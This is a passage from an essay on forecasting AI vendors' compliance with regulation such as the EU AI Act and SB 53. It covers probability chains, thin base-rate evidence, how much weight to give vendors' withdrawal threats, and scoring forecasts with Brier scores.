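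Multiplying also assumes that one "no" rules out compliance, which is too strict. Some firms comply when they don't have to, as many did by appointing data protection officers under GDPR. If a fifth of the vendors that expect nobody to notice a breach are still willing to comply, the chance of passing that question rises from 70% to 76%, and the final estimate rises from 15% to 17%.

The same chain could improve forecasts of total cost. If 22% of vendors comply, the industry will spend about 22% of what a full-compliance forecast predicts, even if the forecast has the cost per product exactly right. OSHA's estimate for coke ovens was wrong for this reason.

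The forecaster should also record what each of the 100 vendors now publishes about its testing. Without that record, nobody will be able to tell in June 2028 which vendors changed their conduct and which already did what the Act requires. The same problem arises with SB 53.

### Thin evidence and strategic threats

These probabilities rest on only a handful of laws, and five of eight start dates holding is weak evidence. If the true rate were 30%, five or more would hold about 6% of the time, and if it were 90%, five or fewer would hold about 4% of the time. The record therefore fits almost any rate between 30% and 90%, which would put the final answer between 7% and 20%. Four of the eight dates also come from the same EU law, so they are not fully independent.

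The objection is a good reason to give ranges and not to trust a difference between 15% and 20%. It isn't a reason to rely on a general impression instead, because that impression comes from the same few laws. The chain at least lets a critic identify which probability they reject. Someone who thinks nearly every vendor will accept that the rule covers it can change 60% to 90% and get 23% for the whole chain.

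Harrington and colleagues' cases of older rules can help forecast how far firms will comply and how quickly costs will fall. They are less useful on whether a rule covers a firm, because it is usually easier to tell whether a factory has a coke oven than whether a score "substantially assists" a recruiter.

Another objection is that companies make threats to change the rule, so taking them at face value will mislead a forecaster. Suppose 20% of vendors would withdraw. All of them threaten to, and so do half of the vendors that would stay, because threats are easy to make. A vendor that threatens to withdraw then has a 33% chance of doing so (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5)), so the threat is weak evidence.

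Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of what it will do than those that don't. Suppose 20% of vendors will leave the European market. Suppose also that half of them tell customers they won't renew European contracts, and that only 5% of the vendors that will stay do the same. A vendor that sends this notice then has a 71% chance of leaving (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.04)).

A firm's threat to withdraw may affect when a rule starts more than whether the firm withdraws. When chief executives wrote to the EU in July 2025 asking it to pause the rule, their letter was a better sign that the rule would change than that their companies would leave. A forecaster who sees a new wave of such letters in 2027 should lower the 70% before changing the 80%. If the EU then postpones the duties again, the forecaster should leave the untested threats out of the base rate instead of counting them as bluffs.

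Scoring each question separately would also gradually improve the evidence. The forecast for the start date can be scored on 2 December 2027, six months before anyone counts the vendors. If the duties apply unchanged that day, the Brier score for the 70% forecast is 0.09; otherwise it is 0.49.
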